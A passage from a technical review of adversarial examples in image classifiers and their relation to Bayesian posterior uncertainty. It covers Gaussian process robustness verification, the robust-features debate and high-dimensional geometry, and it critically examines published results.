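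For example, suppose the mean in $T$ lies between −0.5 and 3, and the variance between 0 and 3. The probability of class 1 can't fall below $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 0.309. The algorithm also evaluates the classifier at some inputs in $T$. If the lowest probability it finds is 0.6, the true minimum lies between 0.309 and 0.6, so the label might or might not change. If the lower limit on the mean were 0.5 instead, the probability couldn't fall below $\Phi(0.5/2)$, or 0.599, which would rule out an adversarial example at once.

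To settle an undecided case, the algorithm splits $T$ into smaller regions and repeats the calculation in the one with the lowest limit. The mean and variance vary less within a small region, so the limits are closer to the real values. The algorithm stops when the gap between the guaranteed minimum and the lowest value found is within a chosen tolerance. Blaas and colleagues prove that this takes a finite number of steps for any tolerance above zero. Stopping early still gives valid limits, but they are wider.

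The exact posterior for classification isn't Gaussian and has no simple formula, so practitioners replace it with a Gaussian approximation. The guarantee is precise for the classifier that uses this approximation. That is the right classifier to test against an attacker, but a better approximation could give a different minimum.

Computing time is the main limit, and nobody can yet use this method to check changes to every pixel of a large photograph. On images of 3s and 8s, with pixels allowed to change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average time on a laptop grew from less than 5 seconds to almost 250 as the number of changeable pixels passed seven. With changes of up to 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds. As with the earlier bound, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of pixels and, when there are several classes, with the number of classes too.

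### Attacks that missed the worst case

Blaas and colleagues compared their calculation with GPFGS, an attack that follows the gradient of a Gaussian process classifier. They used three datasets: 1,200 artificial points in a plane, 4,601 emails described by 11 variables and labelled as spam or not, and 8,403 handwritten 3s and 8s reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. They trained on 1,000 points from each and examined four test inputs closely, one from each of the first two datasets and two from the third.

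The exact method found adversarial examples for all four inputs as the neighbourhood grew. GPFGS found one only for the email. It failed on the point in the plane because the gradient there pointed away from the boundary between the classes, so a larger step in the same direction could never help. GPFGS could change ten pixels of an 8 and three pixels of a 3, but it failed on both digits even when those pixels could take any value.

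A failed GPFGS attack is weak evidence of robustness because GPFGS relies on a linear approximation. An attack that took many small steps from several starting points might have done better. Four inputs are also too few to estimate how often GPFGS misses an adversarial example that exists. The digits' largest neighbourhoods allow changes that a person could easily see, so the result at that size concerns the attack's reliability rather than imperceptible changes. Still, anyone who used GPFGS to study how uncertainty relates to robustness would have classed three vulnerable inputs as safe.

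### Better posteriors and smaller ranges

Blaas and colleagues also tested whether the way a classifier approximates its posterior affects its robustness. The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the posterior's peak and matches its curvature there. Expectation Propagation (EP) fits the mean and variance more globally and is usually more accurate. For 50 random test points from each dataset, they computed the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in the point's neighbourhood, and counted a smaller difference as greater robustness. For the digits, they let only the pixels in one patch vary.

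EP produced more robust classifiers on all three datasets. The researchers also measured how far each approximation was from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior, which they used as the reference.

| Dataset | Laplace: distance from reference | EP: distance from reference | Robustness of EP compared with Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 1.04 | 0.14 | about 5 times greater |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 | smallest advantage of the three |
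| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | about 5 times greater |

The gain in robustness was smallest where the two approximations were almost equally accurate, which fits the researchers' conclusion that a more accurate posterior improves robustness. But the accuracy gap was far larger for the points in the plane than for the digits, while the gain in robustness was about the same for both. Three datasets are too few to show how strong the relationship is.

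The measure is a greater concern, because the range of probabilities can shrink without any label becoming harder to change. Suppose the posterior mean runs from −2 to 2 in a neighbourhood. With a variance of 0 throughout, the probability of class 1 runs from 0.023 to 0.977, a range of 0.95. With a variance of 15, it runs from 0.309 to 0.691, a range of 0.38. The second classifier looks more than twice as robust, but both change their label at the same inputs. This could explain part of EP's advantage. Counting the test points whose label could change would have shown whether it does.

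Robustness also improved as the researchers tuned the kernel more, going from 10 to 40 to 100 evaluations of how well its settings explained the training data. They suggest that more tuning may calibrate the mean and variance better, and contrast the result with deep learning, where others have found that training can reduce robustness. The comparison is loose because a Gaussian process uses all its training labels from the start, and extra tuning changes only a few settings, such as how quickly the function may vary. A setting that makes the mean vary more slowly would improve robustness regardless of how the uncertainty changed.

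Patanè and colleagues found that the robustness of sparse Gaussian processes generally increased with the number of training points. This doesn't show that lower uncertainty caused the increase, because extra data changes the mean as well as the variance.

### Confidence at one point

The mean at the original input also does not determine whether the label changes, because a high mean can fall quickly nearby. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for classifiers with one fixed set of weights. It defines the margin as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. For any margin and any rate of change, however large, some classifier exceeds both at the same point, and its loss there (the error that training minimises) can be arbitrarily small.

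In this construction, class 2 always has a score of 0. Class 1 has a score of $A$ at the chosen point $x_0$, and this score falls by $n$ for each unit of distance in one direction. The margin $A$ and the steepness $n$ can be chosen independently. With $A = 10$ and $n = 1000$, the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 0.99995 at $x_0$, but the two classes tie at a distance of $A/n = 0.01$, and the label changes just beyond that. In the opposite direction, the classifier becomes even more confident in class 1.

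Asante and colleagues use the theorem to argue against choosing training images by their margin or loss alone, since these measures can miss a "hidden cliff" close to a confident point. Their construction doesn't quite show this, because it is equally steep everywhere. The distance from any correctly classified point to the boundary is therefore its margin divided by $n$, so ranking points by margin would order them correctly by vulnerability. Ranking by margin can fail when steepness varies from place to place. For example, suppose two points each have a margin of 10, but the score falls by 10 per unit of distance near the first and by 1,000 near the second. The first would be 1 unit from the boundary and the second 0.01.

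Their experiments give some practical support to the argument. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, is slow, so the researchers attacked only some of the images in each batch. They altered each image in ways that preserve its label and chose the images for which the network's scores changed most relative to the change in the image. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the images attacked in training, the network classified 38.5% of test images correctly under a 50-step attack, compared with about 32% when the images were chosen by margin or at random. However, the alterations included flips, crops and erased regions, which can move an image much further than an attacker's small pixel changes, so the ratio used to choose images doesn't measure steepness only within the attacker's neighbourhood.

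A Gaussian process is more constrained than the classifier in the theorem, because its kernel and training data limit how steep the posterior mean can be. For noise-free regression with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2)$, the mean can't change by more than $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1} y}$ per unit of distance, where $y$ contains the training targets and $K$ the kernel values between the training inputs. For two training points with targets +1 and −1, the limit is about 1.5 if they are 2 units apart and about 20 if they are 0.1 apart. The mean has to go from one target to the other between the two points, so it can be very steep where training points with different labels are close together.

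## Directions the training data leave open and directions they fix

To change the label of an averaged classifier, an attacker needs a direction in which the posterior mean is steep. The posterior variance rises in directions where the plausible functions have different slopes. A direction can have either property without the other, and a short identity relates the two.

### Splitting the average squared slope

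Take an input $x$ and a direction $v$ of unit length. Let $s$ be the slope of one function drawn from the posterior, meaning the change in its score per unit of distance along $v$, and let $m$ be the average of $s$ over the posterior. Writing $s$ as $m + (s - m)$, squaring it and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2] = m^2 + 2m\,\mathbb{E}[s - m] + \mathbb{E}[(s-m)^2] = m^2 + \mathrm{Var}[s].$$

The middle term is zero because deviations from an average themselves average to zero. Differentiation is linear, so the average slope is the slope of the posterior mean. The average squared slope is therefore the squared slope of the posterior mean plus the variance of the slope.

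After a small step of length $t$, the posterior mean has changed by about $tm$, and the posterior variance is about

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] + 2t\,\mathrm{Cov}[f(x), s] + t^2\,\mathrm{Var}[s].$$

The average slope $m$ does not appear in this expression. However steep the posterior mean is, its steepness alone doesn't raise the variance.

For a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, both parts of the identity have exact formulas, because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process. *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that observations of the function's values are enough to calculate the posterior for its slope. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (2019) gives a matrix version of the identity that covers all directions at once and averages over inputs as well as functions.

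The labels affect the slope of the posterior mean but not the variance of the slope. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and 1, the variance of the slope at the halfway point is 0.149, whatever the targets are. If both targets are +1, the posterior mean is flat there, so the average squared slope is also 0.149. If the target at 1 is −1 instead, the mean has a slope of −1.40 and the average squared slope is 2.12.

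### A step of 0.5 in two directions

Suppose an image's score has a posterior mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04, and a positive score means class 1. Along a direction the training data leave open, the slopes of the plausible functions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Along a direction the data fix, the slopes have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.01. For simplicity, the slopes are independent of the score at the original image, and the functions are straight lines over the attacker's step. The attacker moves the image 0.5 along the open direction, or 0.5 along the fixed direction toward lower scores.

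| | Original image | After the open step | After the fixed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Posterior variance | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.040025 |
| Probability of class 1 (probit link) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Share of functions with a negative score | almost 0 | 3% | 99% |

The open step typically moves an individual function's score by about 0.5, up or down. These changes cancel in the average, so the label stays the same, but the variance grows more than sevenfold. The fixed step lowers every function's score by about 1.5 and changes the label, but the variance rises by less than 0.1%. A detector that flags high variance would therefore catch the harmless change and miss the successful attack.

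A simple Bayesian model shows how training data produce the two spreads. Let the score be a weighted sum of uncorrelated coordinates, with a prior variance of 1 for each weight and a noise variance of 1. If a coordinate has a mean square of $\tau^2$ across $n$ training inputs, the posterior variance of its weight, which is the slope in that direction, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + n\tau^2}.$$

If the coordinate is zero in every training input, the data contain no information about its weight, and the standard deviation stays at 1. If instead there are 10,000 inputs and $\tau = 1$, the standard deviation falls to 0.01, and the labels determine whether the slope is near 0, which is safe, or near 3. Larger training sets also reduce the standard deviation, and the next section's argument about data size relies on this.

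Open directions are more dangerous when a single network makes the decision than when the predictions of many plausible functions are averaged. Suppose there are 100 open directions, and each function has independent slopes of about 1 along them. One function's slopes then combine into a gradient with a length of about 10, so a step of 0.5 against that gradient lowers its score by about 5. The same step typically changes the other functions' scores by only 0.5, because their slopes are unrelated. The attack easily defeats the chosen function but barely changes the posterior mean. For some idealised Bayesian neural networks, averaging provably removes the slopes in directions off the data entirely.

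### Patterns that predict the label and reverse easily

Real attacks could exploit either kind of direction. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks often use patterns that help to classify ordinary images. The paper defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and non-robust if an attacker's small changes can remove or reverse that correlation. Training for accuracy alone does not penalize a network for using non-robust features.

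To test this on CIFAR-10, they built a "robust" training set using a network that had undergone adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's last layer before the output responded as it did to the training image. They gave the result the training image's label. This was meant to keep the features the robust network relied on and make all others useless. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. The table gives its accuracy on the original test images. Attack size is the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image.

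| Training | No attack | Attacks up to 0.25 | Attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robust" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the training images made ordinarily trained networks much more robust, though still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with stronger attacks, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Under these attacks, the network trained on robust images got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, so the robust dataset had not removed them.

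Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on images that looked mislabelled. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, and they labelled the image with that class. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when they chose the wrong class at random, and 43.7% when they always used the next class in a fixed order, compared with 10% for guessing.

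The version with the fixed order is stronger evidence despite its lower score. Each picture was labeled as the next class, so a network that learned from the visible object would have learned the wrong answer. To do well on ordinary images, it had to learn from the small perturbations. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% and 33.4% in their replication. These results support the claim that non-robust features are enough to classify images well above chance.

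This matters for model uncertainty because a pattern that predicts the label throughout the training set gives a model good evidence about the slope in that direction. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed two classes with Gaussian distributions, where the ordinary classifier's vulnerability comes entirely from the true distribution of the data. Suppose, for example, that one measurement has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and an independent measurement has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, with the class determining both signs. The best classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but an attacker who can shift the second measurement by 0.2 reduces its accuracy to about 9%.

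The data distribution is known exactly in this example, so there is no model uncertainty. The classifier's posterior variance is zero everywhere, but it's still easy to attack. Collecting more data would not change the weight of 40.

Ilyas and colleagues compared five network architectures and found that those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original network. Separately trained networks seem to share some of the steep directions, as one would expect if the training data had fixed them. Ilyas and colleagues did not measure posterior variance in their image experiments.

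### Adversarial examples that fool one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that attackers can also find adversarial examples without these features. The usual attack repeatedly changes an image in the direction that pushes the target network towards a wrong class. Nakkiran added a requirement that ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, should still classify the image correctly. This discourages changes that would push all the networks towards the wrong class.

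With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the method fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as the usual attack. But only 0.8% of the attempts also made a newly trained network choose the intended wrong class, compared with 52.1% for the usual attack. The new network was not one of the ten used to design the images, so the weakness was specific to the target.

Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the fixed order of classes. A network trained on the usual adversarial examples got 23.7% of ordinary test images right, but one trained on the new examples got only 2.5%. The second network gave 75.9% of the images the next class's label, which shows that it had learned from the visible objects and their false labels. The perturbations in the new examples contained almost nothing that helped classify ordinary images.

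These examples resemble an attack that follows one function's gradient in the open directions and barely affects the other functions. The resemblance isn't exact, since Nakkiran chose perturbations that would not fool the other networks, and ten networks are a small sample of the plausible ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They took the failure to transfer as further evidence that attacks which do transfer rely on such features.

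Noisy labels can also make a network vulnerable. Nakkiran generated images that were almost entirely black or white, added slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. To fit the wrong labels, the network's output had to change sharply between nearby images. A Gaussian process with a suitable noise term could treat the wrong labels as noise and change its output more gradually, so some vulnerability may come from a training method that ignores data uncertainty. Nakkiran does not report whether separately trained networks had the same weak points on these images.

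### Sorting attacks by their effect on other networks

Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks use each kind of weakness. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same settings but different random starting points. They averaged the four networks' outputs for the original image and for the altered one, then compared the two averages using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. They divided this distance by the typical distance between natural images of the two classes involved.

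A score near 1 means that altering the image changes the other networks' responses about as much as replacing it with a natural image of another class would. Crawford and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack changed predictive features. A score near 0 means that the alteration hardly affects the other networks' responses. Crawford and colleagues call such an example an "adversarial bug". They describe the two kinds as ends of a continuous range, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

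The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. It includes networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights that can change slightly with little harm to performance. A dash means Crawford and colleagues give no figure for that size.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
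|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

At the smallest attack size, most successful attacks on an ordinary network relied on weaknesses that the other networks did not share. At 8/255, almost all successful attacks also changed the other networks' predictions. The same shift occurred on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, where the percentage of successful attacks that relied on unshared weaknesses fell from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

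These percentages cover only the adversarial examples that one attack method found. Nakkiran's method succeeded 98.6% of the time at a perturbation size of 8/255, but its examples hardly ever fooled a new network, so networks still have many weaknesses at that size that other networks don't share. The usual attack follows the steepest path and tends to change predictive features when larger perturbations are allowed.

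Sharpness-aware training greatly reduced the number of adversarial bugs but did not make the features more robust. The smallest per-pixel change that manipulated the features averaged 0.013 (about 3/255) with or without sharpness-aware training, and 0.051 after adversarial training. A method that removes unshared weaknesses may therefore leave shared ones unchanged.

The score measures how far the average prediction moves, not how much the networks disagree. Suppose all four networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99, and an attack lowers their average to 0.5. As in the earlier example with two models, the networks may now make conflicting predictions or all give 0.5, and with only two classes the score is the same either way. If the attack makes all four give 0.01, the score is even higher, although the variance is zero.

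A low score from the attacked network does not guarantee high variance among the other four. If their average stays at 0.99, all four must still be close to it, so they barely disagree. Adding the attacked network, now at 0.01, would raise the variance to 0.15. An ensemble can therefore reveal an adversarial bug by including the attacked network or comparing its answer with the others'. The other four networks' average would also give the right label.

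### Directions in which the training images vary

Researchers can also compare the directions of attacks with the variation in the training images. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions, called components, and orders them by how much the images vary along each. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, made this comparison for twelve networks, three on each of four image-classification tasks. For each of 10,000 images per network, Mouton found a nearby point on the boundary between classes and measured how much of the change from the image to that point lay along each component.

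The top components, which account for 70% of the variance in the images, contributed less than about 1% of the change. The lowest components, which account for the last 1% of the variance, contributed between 40% and 80%, mainly because there are so many of them. The components in between contributed the most individually.

A random change to a CIFAR-10 image would also put only a small share along the top components. An image has 3,072 pixel values and as many components. According to *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), 98 of these account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Since the components are in descending order of variance, at most 76 are needed for 70%, and a random change would put at most about 2.5% along them. The high individual contributions of the middle components are therefore better evidence that attacks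 prefer certain directions.

Mouton's measure also sums absolute values, which gives many small changes a lot of weight. If 10 components change by 1 each and 1,000 change by 0.05 each, the small changes make up 83% of that sum but only 20% of the squared length.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) split each adversarial perturbation into a part along the surface on which natural images approximately lie and a part perpendicular to it. The perturbations were almost perpendicular to the surface, and the part along it had only a tiny effect on the classification.

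If the training images do not vary at all in some directions, it follows that attacks mostly use those open directions, where posterior variance would reveal them. The 2023 work on two-layer networks studies such a case, with data confined to a flat subspace and perturbations perpendicular to it. In ordinary gradient descent without weight decay, each update to the first layer's weights is a combination of training inputs. The components of those weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keep their random starting values, and networks with different starting points will usually have different slopes in those directions.

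But real images usually vary a little even in their low-variance directions, and that can be enough to determine the slope closely. In the linear model with 10,000 training inputs, a coordinate with $\tau = 0.1$ has only 1% of the variance of one with $\tau = 1$, yet the standard deviation of its slope is about 0.1. If the average slope is 3, a step of 0.5 changes the output of nearly every plausible function by between 1.4 and 1.6. The variance of the training data along a direction is therefore a poor substitute for posterior variance, which also depends on the number of images, the noise and the prior.

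Low-variance directions can be the most useful for classification. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives the example of telling birds from insects. The presence of a beak separates them, while wing size varies widely but doesn't always separate them, because some insects have larger wings than the smallest birds. In the example with two Gaussian classes, the measurement that varies less is also the better predictor and has by far the larger weight.

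*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) uses "variance" in yet another sense, for how much one function's values vary across the dataset rather than how much the values of many functions differ at a single image. It requires a robust feature to vary in this way so that a constant function doesn't qualify.

Mouton found that networks trained on the same task mostly had similar distributions of change across the components, and suggested that this could explain why attacks transfer. But the measure does not include the sign of each change. Two networks could have steep but opposite slopes in the same direction, so a change that lowers one network's score would raise the other's. To distinguish open directions from fixed ones, researchers would need to record each network's signed slope along the same perturbation, then compare the square of the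 average slope with the variance of the slopes across networks.

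## Why more data should make a model surer of natural inputs than of artificial ones

Cardelli and colleagues suggested that extra training data make a model surer of natural inputs than of artificial ones. They had found that the variance ratio rose with training size on their three digits. One reason to expect this is that natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. New training images come from the same source, so they fall in the same part, and each one reduces the posterior variance mostly at inputs similar to it. Extra data should therefore keep reducing the variance in that part, and reduce it less just outside it.

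Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) point out in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves* that adding training points can never raise a Gaussian process's posterior variance if the kernel stays the same. Artificial inputs then don't become more uncertain, and the ratio can rise only because the variance at the natural input falls faster.

Lederer and colleagues also prove that the variance at an input tends to zero if training points keep accumulating in a ball around it while the ball shrinks to nothing. A dense sample along a line through the input is enough, so the points don't have to surround it. A model can therefore become certain about a natural image without any data on what happens when someone alters it in an unnatural direction.

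### Training data on a line

One case that can be solved exactly is a Gaussian process with prior variance 1 and the squared-exponential kernel $\exp(-r^2/2l^2)$. Here $r$ is the distance between two inputs, and $l$ is the length scale, which sets the distance over which the function's values stay strongly correlated. All the training inputs lie on a straight line, which represents the natural images. The artificial input $x$ is at distance $d$ from the line, and $p$ is the point on the line nearest to $x$.

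By Pythagoras, the squared distance from $x$ to any training input $x_i$ is $d^2$ plus the squared distance from $p$ to $x_i$. The kernel turns this sum into a product:

$$k(x, x_i) = e^{-d^2/2l^2}\,k(p, x_i).$$

Every kernel value for $x$ is therefore the same fraction of the corresponding value for $p$. Let $q = e^{-d^2/l^2}$, the square of that fraction, and let $v$ be the posterior variance at $p$. The training data reduce the variance at $p$ by $1 - v$. The kernel values enter the reduction twice, so at $x$ it is $q(1-v)$, which leaves a variance of

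$$1 - q(1 - v) = (1 - q) + qv.$$

The second term shrinks as data accumulate on the line, but the first does not, because it depends only on the distance from the line.

Suppose the artificial input is $0.3\,l$ from the line, so $q$ is 0.914. If the noise variance is 0.1 and there are $N$ observations at $p$, then $v = 0.1/(N + 0.1)$.

| Observations $N$ | Variance on the line | Variance off the line | Difference | Ratio |
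|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.169 | 0.078 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.095 | 0.085 | 9.61 |
| 100 | 0.0010 | 0.087 | 0.086 | 87.1 |

The model becomes more certain about the artificial input with every row. A hundred observations remove 99.9% of the prior variance on the line and 91% off the line. The ratio rises steeply because the variance off the line approaches 0.086 while the variance on the line keeps falling roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

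A smaller step gives a much smaller ratio. At a distance of $0.05\,l$, the ratio is only 1.02 after one observation and 3.5 after 100. The ratio depends on the size of the alteration relative to the length scale, and a change that is imperceptible to a person may also be small on that scale.

The ratio also depends on the training set containing no artificial inputs. With 100 observations on the line, a single observation at the artificial input would cut the variance there from 0.087 to 0.047 and lower the ratio to about 47. Training on altered images, as adversarial training does, therefore weakens the effect.

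Similarly, the posterior mean at $x$ is the posterior mean at $p$ multiplied by $\sqrt{q}$, which is 0.956 in this example, whatever the training labels are. If the sign of the mean decides the label, the two inputs therefore always get the same label. The artificial input has 87 times the variance of its natural neighbour, but it isn't an adversarial example. A step at right angles to the line can't produce one by itself, because an attacker would also have to move along the line to where the label of the natural inputs changes. The calculation confirms the argument about confidence for artificial inputs in general, but the inputs it describes are not adversarial.

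### Directions in which the data vary a little

Few real datasets lie exactly on a line or a flat surface. The Bayesian linear model from the previous section shows the effect of a little variation. If a coordinate has variance $\lambda$ in the training data (written $\tau^2$ earlier), the posterior variance of its weight is $1/(1 + N\lambda)$. The table compares a coordinate with $\lambda = 1$ to one that barely varies and one that doesn't vary at all.

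| Training inputs $N$ | Weight variance, $\lambda = 1$ | Weight variance, $\lambda = 0.001$ | Ratio of $\lambda = 0.001$ to $\lambda = 1$ | Weight variance, $\lambda = 0$ | Ratio of $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.909 | 92 | 1 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0909 | 909 | 1 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 | 1 | 1,000,001 |

With 100 inputs, the two narrower coordinates look almost alike because the data contain very little information about either weight. Rasmussen and Williams explain that, for Gaussian processes in general, a model can't learn about a component with a small eigenvalue (the counterpart of $\lambda$ here) while the number of observations times that eigenvalue is small compared with the noise. For $\lambda = 0.001$, this product is 0.1 at 100 inputs and 10 at 10,000.

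After that the two cases differ. For $\lambda = 0.001$, the ratio is $(1 + N)/(1 + 0.001N)$, which stays below 1,000 because both variances eventually fall in proportion to $1/N$. The ratio grows without limit only if the data don't vary at all in the direction concerned.

In that direction, however, the average weight stays at the prior value of zero, so moving an input that way leaves the posterior mean unchanged. The ratio therefore grows without limit only where moving the input can't change the averaged classifier's label. To change the label, an attacker has to move the input in a direction in which the training data varied at least slightly.

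### Whether ordinary attacks leave the surface

One premise of the argument is that adversarial examples lie away from the surface where natural images lie. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this on FONTS, a dataset they built from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters at random. Because they know the program, they can search for the image on the true surface closest to any altered image.

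They attacked ordinary networks by allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, then looked for the possible image of the same letter in the same typeface that was nearest to each attacked image. This was almost always the original, so the distance from the surface was about the same as the length of the perturbation, and the attack had left the surface almost at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters, where they approximated the surface around each image using its 50 nearest neighbours.

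This supports the argument, but it doesn't show that attacks point away from the surface more than random changes do. As with Mouton's components, a random change would give much the same result. The search on FONTS could vary only six properties of a letter, such as its position and rotation, so less than 1% of the squared length of a random change to the 784 pixels would lie along the surface.

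Some background pixels in EMNIST are the same in every image, so the data don't vary at all in those directions. Stutz and colleagues note that an image with one of these pixels altered has zero probability under the data distribution. In the linear model, the weight of such a pixel would keep its full prior variance however many characters the model saw. But an attacker who knows this can change only the pixels that do vary.

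Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and found that extra data barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks, except on networks that had undergone adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, a generous limit, so undefended networks might have had little robustness to gain or lose at that size. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, they also measured the average size of the perturbation and reached the same conclusion. They used single networks and didn't measure posterior variance, so their results don't show whether a Bayesian model would have become relatively less sure of the attacked images with more data.

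### Adversarial examples on the surface

Some adversarial examples lie on the surface, and the argument gives no reason to expect the model to be unsure of them. The clearest case is in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million random points, classified 20 million new ones without an error.

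Next they searched for errors with an attack that returns the point to its own sphere after every step, so the result is always a legitimate input with a known label. The data source is as likely to produce it as any other point on that sphere. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

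Errors this rare can be this close to everything because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier's errors fill a single cap covering 1% of the sphere. The cap's edge is only about 0.10 from the equator, and therefore not far from most points. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the errors puts them further away on average, and they estimate the greatest possible average distance as

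$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\mu$ is the error rate, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At an error rate of one in 10 million, this is about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 from 1% would therefore little more than double the distance.

The theorem applies to every classifier of these spheres that makes any errors on them, but geometry alone doesn't force a digit classifier's errors to be close, because images of digits vary much more in some directions than in others. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

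*Distance Learner* (2022) also found adversarial examples for two kinds of model that made no observed test errors: a standard classifier and a network trained to predict the distance to each class's surface. The datasets were concentric spheres, separate spheres and two intertwined spirals known as Swiss rolls.

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the surface for pictures, by adjusting the inputs to an image-generating program instead of changing the pixels directly. For FONTS they used the program that had produced the dataset, and for the other datasets they trained a generative network on each class. These examples took more effort to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and some of the changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. The generative networks were imperfect, so some of the images may have been slightly off the true surface.

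The success rate of these attacks fell as the training set grew, closely following the ordinary test error on FONTS and EMNIST. Stutz and colleagues conclude that such examples are generalisation errors. Extra data therefore help by correcting the mistakes rather than by making them look uncertain, since under this section's argument the model should become surer about everything on the surface.

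Suppose the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs, and the training points are drawn uniformly at random from the spheres. By symmetry, the posterior variance, averaged over possible training sets, is then the same at every point of a given sphere. An attack that stays on the sphere therefore doesn't raise this average just by moving the input. In any one training set, the errors might still lie where training points happen to be sparse, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't check this because they used single networks.

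### Too little data, or the wrong assumptions

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that can represent the right answer exactly. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, one for each axis, and it makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 ($1/1.3^2$) and 1. With unlimited training data, all 500 ended up in that range and there were no adversarial examples. With a million training points, more than 300 were outside it, but the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. This is because, on a typical point, the effects of coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out.

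Many different ellipsoids fit a million points almost perfectly. They may be wrong in different places, in which case averaging their predictions would correct many of the errors. The experiment didn't test this, but it did show that a shortage of data wasn't the only cause of the errors. When training started from coefficients that produced no errors, the average loss improved further, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps because the training objective rewards typical performance, not worst-case performance.

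Gal and Smith reply to the spheres result by changing the model's assumptions. If a model treats all rotations of a point as the same input, one training point from each sphere is enough to classify every other point on that sphere, so the model can't make errors on the spheres. With a suitable measure of uncertainty, its uncertainty would also be high for points off the spheres. But Gal and Smith acknowledge that for natural images it is very difficult to specify which changes should leave the label the same.

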